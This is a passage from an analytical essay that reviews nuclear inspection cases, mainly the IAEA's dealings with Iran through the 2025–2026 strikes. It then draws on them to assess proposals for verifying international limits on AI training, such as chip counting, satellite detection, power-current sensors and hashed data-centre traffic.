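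Parchin, a base near Tehran, was an early test of how far Iran would open its military sites. The IAEA suspected that Iran had once tested explosives for a nuclear bomb in a chamber there, and in early 2012 it asked to see the building. Iran refused for more than three years, while satellite images showed it demolishing structures and removing soil around the building.

Iran finally allowed sampling in September 2015, under a confidential arrangement separate from the main deal. Iranian technicians collected the samples without IAEA inspectors beside them. The agency said it had monitored the process and that the procedure met its standards. Its director general then visited the building. Critics replied that a country under investigation should not collect the evidence itself.

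In December the agency reported finding two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been processed, too few to prove that anyone had used nuclear material there. It also said the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had been used to store chemicals.

New START's escorts also handled the neutron detector, but with inspectors beside them. At Parchin, the IAEA had to monitor the sampling from a distance, which made the result harder to defend in public. Still, the three years of building work probably did more to spoil the evidence than the choice of who took the samples.

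### Strikes on inspected plants

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later expanded its enrichment and stopped applying the extra inspection rules. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. This contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms the IAEA associates with one bomb.

On 31 May 2025 the agency gave its board an assessment of Iran's past activities. The assessment contained clear evidence of safeguards violations but no evidence of a current secret weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. The association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that the board then found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

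On 12 June Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June. Israel started bombing that day, so they never went, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the campaign, and the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Israel had also attacked a site under safeguards in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor.

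Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met (IAEA, 2025). Egypt helped broker an agreement on resuming inspections (World Nuclear News, *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*). In November, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the board in a published statement that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. The board then passed a resolution urging Iran to restore full safeguards and account for its enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling the inspection agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

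On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The targets included Revolutionary Guard command centres, air defences, missile sites and airfields, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that this war also damaged nuclear facilities.

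By November 2026 the agency had very little access left. Its only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Bushehr was undamaged and runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, so inspectors could learn almost nothing there about the missing uranium. They should normally check uranium enriched to 60 percent every month, but they had not been able to verify Iran's stock since the first strikes. They also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

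The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented a visit. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so it is a good source for Iran's position but not for whether Iran is sincere.

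### Did inspections help the bombers?

One of Iran's two accusations against the agency is that its report and the board's vote gave the attackers a pretext. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes how Iran attacked the agency politically after the strikes and accused Grossi of bias. Grossi replied in interviews that June that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. His answer is fair as to the report's contents, but it could not stop other governments from citing the report for their own purposes.

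The second accusation is that the agency passed confidential information to Iran's enemies. No public evidence shows that inspectors' data guided the strikes, and the attackers had other ways to find most of the targets. An Iranian opposition group had exposed Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French leaders had revealed the underground plant at Fordow in 2009. Both sites were visible in satellite images. Israel also killed Iranian nuclear scientists in their homes, which inspectors would have had no reason to locate.

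The Isfahan plant is partial evidence against the accusation. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel network that the attackers bombed, but the agency did not know its exact location and so could not have passed it on.

Even if the agency leaked nothing, its work could be useful to an attacker. It regularly reports to its members, which include Israel and the United States, on how much enriched uranium Iran has and how its plants are operating. These reports are confidential, but journalists at Associated Press and Reuters had both seen the 13 November 2026 report by the end of that day. An attacker could use such figures to decide which plants mattered most.

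Governments also give inspectors intelligence about secret sites. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers this sharing necessary but risky for both sides, and writes that it seemed to become more common during the investigation of Iran. In November 2026 Iran complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and demanded that the agency keep its work confidential. The offer gives Iran another reason to worry about everyone who has seen its plants, though it does not implicate any inspector.

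Inspections after a bombing create a more serious problem. An inspector who visited Natanz or Isfahan now would report which equipment had survived and whether the enriched uranium was still there. The agency needs this information to do its job, but an air force would also want it before attacking again. Covers, escorts and agreed routes can protect information that inspectors do not need, but they cannot hide this information without defeating the purpose of the inspection.

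The access Iran still allows does not show whether it refuses the rest because it fears revealing bomb damage or because it wants to keep the uranium for a nuclear weapon. Iran admitted inspectors to undamaged sites in late 2025, and a government afraid only of revealing damage might have continued to do so. After a second war, however, such a government could see those sites as the next targets.

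### What remains of the firebreak

Vaynman and Volpe claim that inspections of nuclear technology reveal little about a country's other forces because the technology is isolated from them. Nothing in the public record on Iran contradicts this. The strikes of February 2026 hit air defences, missile sites and airfields, but there is no sign that IAEA visits to enrichment plants helped anyone find these targets.

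But their concession that inspections could help an enemy target the nuclear plants matters more for Iran. Those plants were a main reason for the attacks, so an arrangement that exposed Iran's uranium would still leave the country in danger, even if it kept the airfields hidden. The firebreak worked in West Germany partly because nobody was threatening to destroy the sites under inspection.

Iraq shows that cheating can destroy the separation between nuclear work and other secrets that makes inspection safe. Iraq had entrusted the concealment of its weapons programmes to the people who guarded its president. A government that hides a nuclear programme will probably give the job to its most trusted organisation, which is likely to hold other secrets too. The damage may last after the cheating has stopped. The case is not a clean test of a theory about nuclear technology, because UNSCOM was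 also looking for chemical, biological and missile programmes. The IAEA's part of the work went better, and by 1998 the agency had found no sign that Iraq could still make useful amounts of weapons material.

The visitors to China's tunnels were interested in the nuclear secrets themselves, so the tunnels fit neither pattern. Isolation did nothing to protect those secrets, and China apparently thought the contacts were worth the exposure.

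Iran could reduce the danger by moving its uranium abroad. In December 2015 it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under the nuclear deal. Inspectors can check the material there without revealing to an attacker what to bomb in Iran. But Iran would have to give up a stock that it may regard as its best remaining bargaining chip, and inspectors would first have to measure the uranium in Iran to confirm that none was missing.

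## What proposals for monitoring AI take from these cases

Several writers have used the nuclear record to judge whether states could monitor limits on artificial intelligence. Most of their proposals concern training, in which developers create an AI model by running a learning program on thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months. Training usually happens in data centres, as does inference, which is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The writers disagree about what the nuclear cases imply, partly because they want inspectors to check different things.

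### Opposite readings of the nuclear record

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be both hard to distinguish from civilian AI and widely integrated, a combination they call the dead zone. They assume that inspectors would have to examine the AI system itself, since a military system and a civilian one may differ only in their source code. States would refuse, because even a limited look at the algorithms might reveal something about other weapons and commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with AI rather than what AI they possess. A rival could then watch for the effects of an action without entering a laboratory, though it would learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

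The forecast depends on treating AI as a single technology, but its nuclear case covered only the capacity to make fissile material. A closer match in AI would be the capacity to train large models, which requires scarce equipment in large buildings.

Baker takes this narrower view, considering only training that needs very large numbers of advanced chips. For each likely objection, he asks whether some nuclear agreement overcame an equally serious version of it. Governments may not want to disclose where their data centres are, but Washington and Moscow told each other where their missile bases were. Companies may not want inspectors near secret software, but centrifuge operators accepted inspectors and cameras near secret machines. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as those under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or less. He also observes that the strongest nuclear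 monitoring systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with a limited system that governments can easily extend.

This optimism depends on preparations that Baker calls "tall orders", above all a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing what runs on them. He also cites a different nuclear agreement to answer each objection. The superpowers disclosed their missile bases to each other but kept inspectors away from their warhead designs. Countries that opened their nuclear industries to inspection had renounced nuclear weapons. Rivals in AI might have to make several of these concessions at once, to each other, about a technology they have not renounced.

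Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, try to design the missing method. They start from pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small data centres and that armed forces will use AI for secret work. They conclude that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even then, so on that point they largely agree with Vaynman and Volpe. Their scheme for data centres would work roughly as follows:

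1. Hardware in each data centre produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for the data and programs in use. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it will no longer match if anyone changes them.
2. The operator sends the original data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and inspected.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes and test whether the work followed the rules.
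4. The inspecting state learns only the result.

This would be an information barrier the size of a building, and it raises the same problem of trust, because nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore see advantages in separate, simpler devices, which the two sides could make together in older factories. They think such devices might take only months to develop. But each government would still have to let the other inspect and continuously monitor the hardware in all the data centres involved.

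Daley doubts that better instruments alone will solve the problem. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of computation. A government that fears espionage will restrict the data it hands over, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents can use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which makes espionage easier. AI speeds up this cycle because a rival can store today's monitoring data and analyse them later with better models.

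Daley's remedy is "filterability". A monitoring channel should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the channel collected, kept and passed on. The device that protected bomb designs under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty did this, because the secret pulse arrived before the shock wave that the visitors needed. Nobody has shown that the signs of a forbidden training run can be separated as cleanly from an AI company's secrets, and Daley calls it conjecture that such filtering would work against a determined state.

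The nuclear cases support his cycle only in part. The Reagan administration did raise its standard for measuring underground tests as the science improved. But Washington had reduced its demand for test-ban inspections from 20 a year to seven. Fear of disclosure can also lead a government to accept less verification, as it did in 1987, when Washington gave up inspections of suspect missile sites after considering that Soviet inspectors would visit American ones.

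Daley adds that an agreement must benefit both sides. A country that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has little reason to let a rival watch its progress. Dodge and Hochberg reject such agreements outright in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026).

### What the Uppsala data show

The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* is a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University in Sweden. In April 2026 more than 20 teams spent two days using it to look for lessons for AI, so the results are exploratory. Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used the same 99 mechanisms but counted 31 agreements. Both teams sorted the mechanisms by who does the inspecting. Their percentages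 imply these numbers:

| | Treaties between two states | Treaties among several states |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 58 | 20 |
| An international body inspects | 3 | 18 |

International bodies carry out only 21 of the 99 mechanisms, but these include nine of the 13 that involve a challenge to a state's compliance. They also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. All ten promises not to interfere with satellites and other national technical means are in two-party treaties.

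Leklem and Maheshwari conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, and unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government had to accuse another. They also expect staffing problems, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who left for one of those companies would bring knowledge of what they had seen at its competitors.

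The link between the number of parties and the type of inspector is strong but unsurprising, since trading visits is easier for two states than for a hundred. The finding about challenges rests on only 13 cases. The data cover only agreements that governments reached, so they can't show how often fear of disclosure prevents one.

A third team, Miars, Riley and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. The score combines six features, and the team gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access:

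| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average. Miars and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had the same reasons and ability to demand inspections. The Iran deal doesn't fit this explanation, because only Iran opened its plants. Miars and colleagues think AI developers could accept reporting rules more easily than deep access to their systems. The score doesn't show how much of that access developers would tolerate, because it measures how far inspectors may go and not what other information they learn in the process.

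### A data centre and a nuclear plant compared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, assumes that intelligence agencies already know where the large data centres are. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. The estimate was probably too low, but it is similar to the number of sites the IAEA inspects.

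Smaller sites are much harder to find. A data centre with 1,000 chips uses the same sort of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. How much this matters depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a fixed total of computation, with ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would reach the lowest ceiling in 29 days and the highest in 79 years. Better algorithms let developers do more with less computation, so governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling to cover models with the same abilities.

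States have hidden nuclear plants too, but uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find after the equipment has gone. Chips leave no such trace, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that, unlike nuclear material, they can't be detected at a border by radiation. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, so governments could track new ones from the factory. Tracing those already sold is harder. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but its catalogue of identified data centres covers only 15 percent of them.

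Koopmanschap and Barten find that the eight proposals focus more on monitoring known data centres than on finding hidden ones. Nuclear safeguards had the same weakness before inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

A visitor to a data centre could learn more of value than a visitor to a power station. Counting the chips shows how much computing power a country has, much as weighing uranium shows how much fuel it has. To check a particular training run, a monitor might also want to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. According to Daley, this information could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, which sites support national-security work and how a leading company organises its research. The trained model itself could also be copied, which would give a thief the finished product, whereas someone who steals a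 centrifuge design still has to build the centrifuges.

The greatest difference from nuclear monitoring is that an enrichment plant only enriches uranium, while the same cluster of AI chips can run a shopping assistant, medical research, intelligence analysis and military planning, perhaps on the same day. Nuclear facilities were isolated, so inspectors could visit them with less risk of exposing unrelated secrets. The owners of a shared data centre would have to create that separation, which is why Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware.

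That may become harder with time, as it did with satellites in the 1970s. An essay from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) urges governments to agree on limits while their armed forces can still do without autonomous systems.

The use of a data centre can also change much faster than that of a centrifuge plant. Rearranging the pipes in a centrifuge plant takes long enough for a surprise visit to catch it, but a chip can switch from permitted inference to forbidden training within seconds, and an operator could stop the training before inspectors had passed the gate. A large training run would still need thousands of chips for weeks, so pausing for visitors would only delay it. To detect the run, monitors would need a continuous record of how the chips were used over those weeks, which would reveal more to a rival than an occasional visit.

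### Which nuclear techniques have a counterpart

| Nuclear technique | Counterpart for AI | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs of silos | Satellite photographs of data centres | Works for large sites |
| Counting missiles against a declaration | Counting chips against a declaration | Possible now, if states allow access |
| Radiation test of a covered object | Measuring the current a chip draws | Works in small tests |
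| Monitors at a factory gate | Recorders on a data centre's network cables | Designed but not built |
| Information barrier | Neutral data centre | Proposed, though some chips already have features it could use |

Counting chips is the simplest of these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could begin immediately, but inspectors would need to enter the data centres. It also describes an alternative in which chips report their own location. This would avoid many visits but require both sides to trust the chips.

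The closest counterpart to a radiation detector is a sensor on the power supply. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached one to a single AI chip and recorded about 23 hours of its current. A program learned the current pattern of the declared work and flagged anything different. It caught nearly all the forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise, usually within seconds. Kimpson also summarises two other tests from 2026, which distinguished training from other work well but did worse against some disguises.

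These results are encouraging because the sensor never reads the data or the model. But Kimpson's method needs a complete and accurate recording of the permitted work for comparison, and a dishonest operator might corrupt it. The monitor could then miss forbidden training without any sign of failure. Warhead inspectors have a similar problem with templates, which are only as reliable as the reference warhead. The test also used a small model on one chip, while a large data centre has tens of thousands of chips working together.

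Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a system like the American post at Votkinsk. Devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would compute hashes, or fingerprints, of all the traffic. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the traffic. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching originals to a secure facility. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰), however much traffic there was.

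The design also protects the host, because passive splitters in the optical fibre would let the operator see everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that it contained only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables, but it wouldn't stop the work or keep someone from carrying the results out by hand. At Votkinsk, inspectors could ignore anything smaller than a rocket stage, so most Soviet secrets passed through the gate unexamined. A trained model can fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a size rule can't separate a forbidden model from the host's other secrets, because both are data. Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of physically guarding the site to others.

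Governments might also want to limit research into new training methods, which can need far less equipment than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such limits, including ways to uncover secret projects and monitor declared organisations.

### What the United States and China have agreed

During Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, although the American one uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". In November, according to the US government, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans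 should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

As of December 2026, no inspection regime for AI exists. The incident channel exposes very little, because each government decides what to tell the other. Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on behaviour mainly because a rival can observe compliance from outside. The promise about military decisions is such a rule, but a rival that observes a missile strike can't see whether a person approved it. To check, its inspectors would need access to the other side's command systems, which armed forces guard at least as closely as their warheads.
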